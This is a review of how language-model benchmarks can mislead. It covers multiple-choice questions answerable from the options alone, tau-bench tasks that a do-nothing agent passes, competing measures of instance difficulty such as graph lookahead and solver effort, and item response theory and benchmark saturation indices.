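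| Model | ARC, direct answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made little difference either, increasing its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

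On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question than without it, so the options alone cannot explain their normal scores. On SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. Those normal scores are therefore little evidence that the models can answer graduate-level questions. When the same models wrote out their reasoning, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it, which makes their normal scores in that setting better evidence of ability.

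*From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 current models on four medical benchmarks, first in the usual multiple-choice format and then without the answer options, using another language model to grade the answers. Removing the options widened the gap between the large and small models from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and the gap widened for all six pairs of models from the same provider. The options had evidently helped the small models more, making them look closer in ability to the large ones than they were.

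### Whether guessing the question is a flaw

Balepur and colleagues argue that a multiple-choice question is not necessarily defective if a model can answer it without seeing the question itself. A student who half remembers a topic can often rule out some options and infer what is being asked, which takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. They argue that models often do the same.

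Their evidence comes from the models' reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. One of the researchers sorted 180 choices-only traces on ARC, from three models, by the strategies in them. Some strategies were plainly shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered that.

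In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It rated a question about renewable resources as more likely than one about metals, and chose trees. This required knowledge of which resources are renewable, which is presumably what the question was meant to test. It also required familiarity with what examiners tend to ask, which is not scientific knowledge.

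On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model got the answer right and 9% of the time when it got the answer wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

These figures are consistent with the models working out the question first, but also with the models picking an option on a hunch and then making up a question to fit it. If the hunch is "trees" and the answer is trees, the obvious question to make up is one about renewable resources, which will probably match the original. If the original question was about metals, both the answer and the made-up question will be wrong. Leakage is a third possibility. None of the guesses reproduced the original wording exactly, but a model could remember a question without remembering it word for word, and Balepur and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

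The study's other results do little to settle the matter. Traces in which the model guessed at the question were no more likely to end in a right answer than other traces. On ARC, shallow cues were associated with wrong answers, but on MMLU no strategy clearly predicted success or failure. The labels also rest mostly on one person's judgement, although a second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed on 93% of the labels.

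The traces may also not describe how the models reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models kept the same answer after adding reasoning far more often than chance. GPT-5 correctly identified which option a model had picked from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted cues in 42 questions, such as a duplicate of the right option, the models always either mentioned the cue or changed their answer. But a model that picked its answer first and justified it afterwards would also pass the first two checks. This possibility is harder to dismiss because choices-only accuracy hardly depends on whether the model writes a trace. The researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

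Still, a few clear cases are enough to refute the view that every right answer from the options alone is a flaw, and the trace about trees looks like one. The 180 hand-sorted traces can't show how common such cases are. In the medical study, which offers a rough comparison, the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from the options, and models that reconstructed more also scored higher on the normal test. *From Small to Large* points out that easy questions may simply be easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

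Accuracy on the full questions is another kind of evidence, and using it doesn't mean relying on a single trace being accurate. Balepur and colleagues, who built BenchMarker, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, found that models were much more accurate on questions they could also answer from the options alone. But the models were slightly less accurate on questions the toolkit flagged for shortcuts than on others. An evaluator who deleted every question that models can answer from the options alone would see scores fall sharply and might blame shortcuts, even though much of the fall came from removing questions whose subject matter the models knew.

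When a question has a real shortcut, rewriting it can be better than deleting it. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly by choosing the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which tests the same chemistry, and the model chose the glass bottle.

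### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Benchmarks for agents usually have no answer options to exploit, but some give credit to an agent that skips the whole task. The best-known example is tau-bench, in which the agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. A proper refusal leaves the database unchanged, and often no text is required, so an agent that stops immediately also passes.

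*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Even an airline score of 50% guarantees only that an agent completed about 19% of the tasks that require it to do something, because the rest of its passes could come from tasks that require nothing.

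To reward reliability, one of tau-bench's measures counts only the tasks that an agent passes in every one of several attempts. An agent with an even chance of success on each attempt passes four in a row only about 6% of the time, but the do-nothing agent scores 38% however many attempts there are.

These tasks are not easy for every agent. The GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, so it must have failed some tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, presumably by making a change it should have refused to make. The tasks therefore test whether an agent that tries to be helpful will refuse when it should. But the grader gives the same score to an agent that checked the ticket and refused as to one that never opened the booking. Deleting the tasks would remove the do-nothing agent's undeserved credit, but it would also remove the test of refusal. Requiring the agent to give the reason for the refusal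 would remove the undeserved credit and keep the test, provided that the grader could recognise a correct reason.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such faults. It distinguishes outcome validity, which means that a positive result from the grader indicates success at the task, from task validity, which means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Zhu and colleagues treat the do-nothing result mainly as a failure of task validity, and they found faults of that type in 7 of the 10 benchmarks they assessed. The checklist also asks developers to publish the scores of trivial agents, including one that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues did this for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, and the do-nothing agent scored 0%.

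A careful grader can still pass an empty run. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) fed altered records of past runs to tau-bench's grader. It passed a correct run, but failed the same run after they corrupted one change to the database, and failed another run with a wrong answer. However, it passed an empty run on 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks required no database change and no text. That is 4.3%, a little below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues reported.

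An agent can also get credit for work that the software around it does. ComtradeBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests how well agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Originally, the surrounding program retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The original grader also checked only the form of the submission, without comparing the records with the true ones. When Zhang and colleagues made the models do the retrying, deduplicating and submitting, and graded the records against the truth, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The two models at zero never submitted usable records, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would have handled the service's faults.

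### Which ability the strategy uses

If a baseline that sees only part of the input or an agent that does nothing can pass an instance, that is a reason to look closer. The pass is misleading if the strategy doesn't use the ability the instance was written to test. Natural language inference tests whether a model can judge how two sentences relate, so a strategy that sees only one of them can't be using that ability. The same applies to an agent that never looks up the ticket. Science questions are harder to classify because the options contain some of the science. Choosing trees because they are the only renewable resource listed uses the relevant knowledge, but no science is needed to choose 1.5 because it is the messiest number. If the question about trees were part of a reading-comprehension benchmark, choosing trees without reading the passage would count as a shortcut.

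Evaluators can apply the test without relying on a model's own account of its reasoning. They can adapt Srikanth and Rudinger's method of changing the context to multiple-choice questions by keeping the options and changing the question so that a different option is right. If the options are again oil, coal, trees and aluminum, but the question is now "Which of these is a metal?", a model that uses the question will answer aluminum, while a model that was choosing from the options alone will still answer trees.

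## What makes an instance hard, and for whom

An instance that no known trivial strategy can solve may still be easy for a solver with the ability being tested. A benchmark designer who wants to select hard instances therefore also needs a measure of difficulty. Researchers use five main kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much the instance contains | Nodes in a graph |
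| Search depth | How far ahead a solver must look to choose the right next step | Rounds of search from the start |
| Solver cost | Work that an exact program does to find the answer | Dead ends that a logic solver runs into |
| Human performance | How people fare on the instance, or expect to | Share of students who get it wrong |
| Model performance | How a group of language models fares | Share of models that get it wrong |

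These measures can conflict even on a toy case. A knapsack instance with 24 items is large, but if all 24 fit, the answer is to pack everything.

Size is the easiest measure to obtain, since a designer can set it before generating any instances. Human measures take more work. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives as examples the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, and expert ratings of GPQA's questions. It notes that such labels mainly reflect what people find difficult. The evaluation group METR grades tasks for agents by how long they take people.

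### Lookahead and NLGraph's hard split

NLGraph is a benchmark of graph problems written out as text. One task gives the model a list of links and asks whether a path joins two nodes. The benchmark's easy, medium and hard splits depend on the number of nodes. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the hard split and required them to give the whole path. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96% and 99%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, scored 75% and 79%.

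These graphs are large, but finding a path through them takes little search. To measure this, Rameshkumar and colleagues used lookahead, the number of breadth-first search steps needed to know which link to follow next to reach the goal. Breadth-first search explores everything one link away from the start, then everything two links away, and so on.

Their example has five one-way links: 5→4, 5→3, 4→1, 3→6 and 2→3. The task is to get from node 5 to node 6. The first search step finds nodes 4 and 3, and either could be the correct first move. The second finds node 1 by way of 4 and node 6 by way of 3. The correct first move is therefore to node 3, and the lookahead is 2.

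Lookahead can be much smaller than the length of the path. If 5→3 were the only link out of node 5, the first move would be forced and the lookahead would be 1, however far away the goal was. If both links out of node 5 were present but the goal lay 50 links beyond node 6, the search could still stop at the third step, when the branch through node 4 ends at node 1.

Graphs in NLGraph's hard split have at least 26 nodes, and each possible link is present with a probability of at least 0.3. In random graphs of this kind, the average path length is approximately

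(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 1/2

where N is the number of nodes and p is the probability of a link. With N = 26 and p = 0.3, this is about 1.8. Lookahead is never greater than path length, so the average lookahead is at most about 1.8 too. Adding nodes at the same link probability would not help. With 100 nodes, the average path length falls to about 1.7, because each node then has about 30 neighbours. The list of links gets longer and the search gets slightly shallower.

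### Raising the lookahead

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset to test models on deeper searches. It has 2,220 generated instances, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches (links out of the start node), plus a set of unbranched chains. Each graph appears in two forms. In path-finding, the model receives numbered links and must give a complete path. In proof planning, the nodes become made-up properties and the links become rules such as "everyone who is A is B", and the model only has to give the next step of the proof.

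Accuracy fell abruptly in both forms. In path-finding, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The full version of o3, which the researchers could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, got 10% right with two branches and none with more. In proof planning, accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of around 16 to 32.

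A solver that picks one of B branches at random gets the next step right with probability 1/B. In proof planning, accuracy levelled off at around this rate, 50% with two branches and 25% with four, so a score of 50% on two-branch instances is not evidence of search. Guessing earns almost nothing in path-finding, because a lucky first move does not produce the rest of the path.

The difference between the two forms shows that lookahead alone does not determine an instance's difficulty, and the chains show this more clearly. A chain has a lookahead of 1 at any length, yet the models did badly on long ones. When the researchers listed a chain's links in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. Much of the difficulty on chains must therefore come from finding the next link in a long, shuffled list.

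DeepSeek-R1's mistakes also support this. The researchers read its reasoning on 20 branching instances where it had wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them it had overlooked a link it needed partway along, and in 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. Even small error rates compound over a long path. A solver that followed each link correctly 99% of the time would complete a 100-link path 37% of the time and a 300-link path only 5% of the time. Search still matters, since the models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches. But raising the lookahead also lengthens the path and the list, so the lookahead at which performance collapses doesn't measure only how deep a model can search.

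Output limits do not explain the collapse, because the reasoning models rarely reached them and tended to write less as the lookahead rose.

Difficulty also depends on what a model has been trained on. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on proof-planning instances from a modified version of the dataset, starting with low lookaheads and raising them in stages. The model reached 98% accuracy on instances with lookaheads up to 256 without writing out any reasoning. When it was trained on the full range of lookaheads from the start, its accuracy levelled off at about 45%. With staged training, this very small model could therefore handle proof-planning instances with a lookahead of 200, which were far too hard for o3.

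### Lookahead in real graphs and proofs

Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured lookahead between pairs of nodes in large real networks. A lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile in a knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata and in a pool of 24 other datasets, including citation and biomedical networks, so only about 1% of pairs lie in the range where path-finding collapsed. Branching is a bigger obstacle, because seven branches was at the 75th percentile and some nodes have thousands.

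These figures weight every pair of nodes equally, but people do not ask about random pairs. Someone who asks how two drugs interact probably has a short connection in mind. A question about a chain of asteroid discoveries, one of the researchers' examples, needs 177 steps.

For mathematical proofs, the researchers used the number of lines as a proxy for lookahead. In NaturalProofs, a collection of real proofs, the median was 16 lines and the 75th percentile was 32. At face value, about half of these proofs are in the range where proof planning collapsed, which fits poorly with their conclusion that the models can handle most real cases.

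The number of lines is probably a poor stand-in for difficulty. The researchers justify it on the grounds that a prover can make unlimited deductions at almost any step. But a competent prover ignores nearly all of them, and many lines in a proof follow from the one before with no serious alternative. Recent results also make it hard to believe that models fail at 32 lines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on a bound of 240, and a proof of that is unlikely to be short.

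### Newer models on graphs

The original experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested newer models on real citation networks hidden in about 200,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. A question's depth is the number of papers on the path from the starting paper to the target. Decoy paths of the same length ensure that the model has to search that far.

Across three types of question, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 83% and 87% at depths up to 16 and 59% at depth 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% at depth 8 to 54% at depth 32. These declines come at much smaller depths than those in path-finding on the Deep Reasoning Dataset, but the tasks are not directly comparable because here the model must also find the relevant papers in a very long text. Tran and Saparov varied reasoning effort on three models, not including GPT-5.6 Sol, and more effort did not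 reliably help.

The type of question changed which networks were hard. When the question was whether a paper was reachable, or which of several was, accuracy fell with depth, and the size of the network had a weaker effect. When the task was to count all the reachable papers, depth had no consistent effect but size had a large one. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on counting fell from 79% to 25% as the networks grew from 100 papers to 250. Depth would therefore be a useful measure of difficulty for the first two types of question, but not for counting.

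An answer option that is never correct can make an instance harder for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored 68% on the multiple-choice questions. Adding the option that none of the papers was reachable lowered its score to 14%, because it chose that option 85 times out of 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

Which problems are hardest can also depend on the model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models random lists of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. With 144 variables, the longest chains occur when the list has about 70 equalities. At about 360 equalities, nearly all the variables are connected, mostly by shorter chains. DeepSeek-R1 made most of its errors near 70 equalities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode made most of its errors near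 360, where it was wrong more than 80% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3.2's errors to the complexity of the graphs, but a simpler explanation would be that the model answers "no" by default when the list doesn't state an equality. Near the second point, almost every pair of variables is equal, but the list states only about 3.5% of the equalities, so a solver that said "yes" only to those would be wrong about 95% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on about 4% of the stated equalities, 58% of equal pairs two steps apart and 85% of equal pairs three steps apart. Random guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time, so the model must have been answering "no" to most of the longer chains.

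None of this was hard for newer reasoning models. The error rates of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode peaked at about 1%.

### Hard for a solver

How much work an exact solver does looks like a more principled measure, because it reflects how much search at least one good method needs to solve an instance. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether this measure predicts how well language models do on logic formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions on true/false variables, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition.

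Researchers often make such formulas harder by changing the number of conditions per variable. That ratio is visible in the formula's text, so a model's errors may depend on the ratio rather than on the search required. Verma therefore compared two families of formulas with almost the same ratio and the same maximum length of condition. Both are built from graphs, and none of the formulas can be satisfied. In the first family, the graphs are expanders, which are very well connected, and any proof by the standard method (resolution) is exponentially long. In the second, the graphs are shaped like ladders, and short proofs exist. At about 60 variables, a solver called Glucose hit 51 times as many dead ends on the expander formulas as on the ladder formulas, on average. Five other solvers also found the larger expander formulas harder.

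Language models did worse on the ladder formulas than we would expect if the amount of computation a solver needs predicted difficulty for them. The table shows the percentage of answers that three models got right on these formulas and, for comparison, on two sets of random formulas.

| Formulas | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | Cannot be satisfied | 18 | 53 | 30 |
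| Ladder | Cannot be satisfied | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, many conditions | Cannot be satisfied | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, few conditions | Can be satisfied | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on the ladder formulas and Mistral 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. Pooled over the three models, the difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The random formulas with many conditions were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, but two of the models got almost none of them right.

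The result is narrower than the 51-fold figure suggests. Verma tested the language models on formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, because larger ones would have pushed their accuracy towards the floor. At 12 to 24 variables, Glucose's average effort differed only three- to fourfold between the families, so the models may not have faced a difference large enough to affect their accuracy.

The models also gave only a verdict, without a proof. No expander or ladder formula can be satisfied, so accuracy on them is the share of times a model answered "unsatisfiable". Random guessing would have scored 50% on both families, and only one of the six scores is higher. Llama 4 gave the right verdict on every satisfiable formula and the wrong one on every random formula with many conditions, so it may have been calling most formulas satisfiable without solving them. There is little reason to expect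 any measure of search effort to predict the verdicts of models that mostly cannot do the task.

A reasoning model might have been a better test, but Verma excluded one, gpt-oss-120b, because it gave no usable verdict on 189 of 243 formulas. Another, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was tested only for how much it wrote. It wrote more on the ladder formulas than on the expander formulas when limited to about 16,000 tokens. When the limit was doubled and the formulas were larger, it wrote more on the expander formulas, though that difference could be chance.

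Verma also ran a test that does not depend on comparing families. It took five formulas stating that too many pigeons can't each have their own hole, renamed the variables and shuffled the conditions. Neither change affects the logic or the shortest possible proof. Llama 4 was hardly affected, but Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, which no measure based on a formula's logic can explain.

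### Hard for people and hard for models

If proof length and solver effort are unreliable guides, a designer can look at who gets an instance wrong. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this for six datasets in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. For maths competitions, programming contests and chess puzzles, they calculated difficulty from the results of human contestants. For GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande (a test of common sense), they used the results of thousands of language models. They calculated most of the ratings with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. For programming and chess, they adapted a rating system for chess players, treating each attempt as a game between a person and a problem.

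The language models that Ding and colleagues tested mostly did worse on problems rated harder, though Claude 3 Opus did better on the hardest chess puzzles than on somewhat easier ones. The researchers also asked 50 people which of two problems was harder and compared their answers with the ratings, which were based on models. Agreement was highest on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, many participants struggled to rank the problems. Ding and colleagues still suggested that many models together could substitute for a crowd of people on some tasks.

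Later evidence is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) calculated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and compared it with school grade, question length, number of reasoning steps and similar measures. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length on MATH, and 0.49, for number of steps on GSM8K. But the correlation was −0.08 for number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings for maths questions and difficulty calculated from 35 models' answers.

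Some of this disagreement may come from poor measures of human difficulty. Answer length and school grade are crude guides to what people find hard, and Kordi and colleagues note that such measures do not consistently agree with one another. Human answers allow a fairer comparison. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better where people did. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles with no correct human judgments and 47% of those with three. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct human judgments, so a hard subset based on human failures would have been fairly easy for that model.

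The difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for a model may grow as the model reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict which questions it would get wrong, and compared those predictions with difficulty calculated from students' results. The correlation fell as the model's reasoning effort rose.

Asking a language model to rate difficulty does not solve the problem. In Ding and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo's difficulty rankings matched people's judgments less closely than ratings based on models' results did. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at matching the difficulty students experienced, and that models tended to agree with each other rather than with students.

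### Hard as worded, and hard for now

A model may also fail a task because of how it is worded. *Assessing Programming Task Difficulty for Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) proposed HardEval, a method that gives each programming task to five models in 18 wordings, some more detailed than others, and averages how correct the resulting programs are. By this measure, only 21% of the tasks in one benchmark and 27% in another were hard. One task was rated easy even though four of the five models had failed it in its original wording.

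A later version of the work, *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024), describes two tasks whose order of difficulty reverses when they are reworded. The first asked for a database query, and all five models wrote it correctly from the original wording, which included an example of the finished query. Without the example, the task's difficulty was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second asked for a program to check that a list was sorted and that no number appeared more than twice. All five models failed the original wording, which had a confusing phrase about duplicates, but over many wordings the task's difficulty was only 0.17. Human developers rated the two tasks 3 and 4 out of 6. A benchmark designer who kept only the tasks that all five models failed as originally worded would have kept the sorting task and dropped the query.

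Which instances are hard for models also changes as new models are released. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed two settings for the newer model's run, which may account for some of the rise. Even so, the instances that the older model failed would make a poor hard subset for the newer one.

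Calling an instance hard is therefore informative only with a stated measure and solver. NLGraph's hard split consists of random graphs with at least 26 nodes, so the inputs are long but may not require deep search. EHOP-HARD is defined more precisely, as random instances on which one named greedy rule fails. If the measure is the failure of language models, the label should also give the models, their reasoning settings, the wording and the date. The measure must also suit the claim. Showing that a model can plan many steps ahead requires instances with high lookahead, and chains of the same length to show how much of the difficulty comes from reading a long list.

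## Whether ability can be measured only on difficult instances

The strong version of the case for hard subsets is that results on easy instances are no evidence of ability, so only difficult instances can measure it. The weak version is that easy instances are poor evidence about capable models, which get nearly all of them right.

The strong claim fails even for instances that a trivial strategy solves. A right answer to one of these does not show whether the model has the ability or only knows the strategy, but a wrong answer is evidence that it has neither. For example, testing only on a hard subset would have missed GPT-4o's many failures on knapsack instances that a greedy rule solves. The weak claim is a matter of degree, so testing it requires a way to calculate how much evidence an answer provides.

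### How much one item adds

Item response theory, which Ding and colleagues used for most of their difficulty ratings, offers such a calculation. In a common version, the probability P that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, a is the item's discrimination, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The scale has no natural zero, so only the gap between θ and b matters.

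The information that the item provides about θ is

a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An item is most informative when the model is as likely to fail as to succeed, because P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5. The table gives the values for a = 1.

| Item compared with the model's ability | Chance of a right answer | Information | Items needed to equal one matched item |
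|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 unit too easy | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 units too easy | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 units too easy | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |

A hundred matched items would give a standard error of 0.2, and so would about 550 items that are three units too easy. Enough easy items can therefore measure a strong model, though inefficiently. The number needed depends heavily on the discrimination, a. If a is 2, one matched item gives as much information as about 100 items that are three units too easy.

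The formula is symmetrical. An item three units too hard also provides 0.045, because the model will almost certainly fail it. The theory thus favours items that match the model's ability over the hardest ones available. Ranking small models on unsolved research problems would be as useless as ranking the best models on primary-school sums.

On multiple-choice questions, an item that is too hard for a model is less informative than one that is too easy by the same amount, because a right answer to a very hard question is usually a lucky guess. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the theory with two more parameters. The guessing rate is the chance that a model with very little ability gets the item right, and feasibility is the chance that a very able model does. With a guessing rate of 25%, perfect feasibility and a = 1, the paper's information formula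 gives 0.15 for an item matched to the model's ability, 0.033 for one three units too easy and 0.006 for one three units too hard. The too-easy item is therefore about six times as informative as the too-hard one.

These figures are averages over right and wrong answers, which can differ greatly in how much information they provide. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's ability is three units above an item's difficulty or only one. The model has a 95% chance of answering correctly in the first case and 73% in the second, so a right answer does little to distinguish them. A wrong answer is much stronger evidence, because it is 5.7 times as likely in the second case. A few errors on easy questions can therefore matter more than a long run of successes, provided that the answer key is right.

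These calculations assume that a single ability governs every item. Zhou and colleagues think this generally holds for language-model benchmarks, but some of the results in earlier sections fit it badly. If a single ability governs every item and all items have the same discrimination, the easier of two items is easier for every model. Yet in Verma's tests, Llama 3.3 did better on the ladder formulas than on the expander formulas, while Llama 4 did better on the expander formulas. Where items draw on separate abilities, a difficult item for one ability can't replace an easy item for another. For example, an airline agent's skill at rebooking flights doesn't predict whether it will refuse a forbidden refund, however difficult the rebooking.

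### The difficulty ceiling of older benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues applied the theory to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question part of GPQA. They used neural networks to estimate each model's ability and each item's four parameters. Item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Nearly every item's difficulty was therefore at least two units below those models' abilities. With a = 1 and no guessing, such an item provides at most 42% of the information of an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

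The gap may be smaller than it looks. Each item had only 12 right-or-wrong results, one per model, from which to estimate four parameters. If all the models fail an item, it may be too hard for them or it may be unanswerable. The results are the same in both cases, so the estimation can attribute the failures to high difficulty or to low feasibility. The three benchmarks with the highest average difficulty (TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond) also had the three lowest averages for feasibility. Zhou and colleagues take low feasibility as a sign of vague or badly designed questions.

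Later scores suggest that many of the GPQA Diamond questions were hard rather than infeasible. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 87.7% for the newer model Grok 4, so most of the questions must have been answerable. Some items that Zhou and colleagues' method rated as infeasible may only have been difficult, in which case the benchmarks' difficulty ceiling was higher than they estimated.

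Their other experiment is better evidence for the weak claim. They ranked the models by score on various sets of items and compared each ranking with one from public sites where people vote for the answers they prefer. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Items used | Strong models only | Strong and weak models |
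|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.238 | 0.644 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.238 | 0.644 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.905 | 0.689 |

These values fit a comparison of seven strong models and three weak ones. The strong models make 21 pairs. The full set of items put 13 of these in the same order as the human votes, little better than chance, while the 1,000 most informative items put 20 in that order. All ten models make 45 pairs, and the full set ordered 37 of them correctly. Since 13 of those were pairs of strong models, the other 24 must be all the pairs with at least one weak model. The full set, in which most items were easy for the best models, therefore correctly ordered every pair that included a weak model but did little to separate the strong ones.

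The selected items had the opposite problem, getting only 18 of the 24 pairs with a weak model right if the same 1,000 items were used for both comparisons. The figure of 0.905 also warrants caution because it depends on seven models from about 2024, human votes reward style as well as correctness, and Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of selecting items. But the random 1,000 items did no better than the full set, so the improvement came from which items they chose, not from using fewer.

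### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models is often called saturated. Akhtar and colleagues use the term only when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated. They studied 60 text benchmarks and calculated a saturation index for each.

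The index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It starts with the standard error of the difference between them,

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

where m is a discounted number of questions. R is the gap s₁ − s₅ divided by SE, and the index is exp(−R²). If the gap is zero the index is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high and a value of 0.9 or more very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

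The discount greatly affects these numbers. The usual formula for sampling error sets m to the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, so 500 questions count as about 22 and 2,500 count as 50. They do this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise seem unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation without the discount for their five worked examples.

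| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index as published | Index without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

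Math-500 drops from very high saturation to low, and LiveCodeBench from high to very low. Akhtar and colleagues report the same sensitivity across all 60 benchmarks. Without the discount, the benchmarks stay in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same saturation band out of five. Their ranking is therefore fairly robust, but their finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated depends on the discount.

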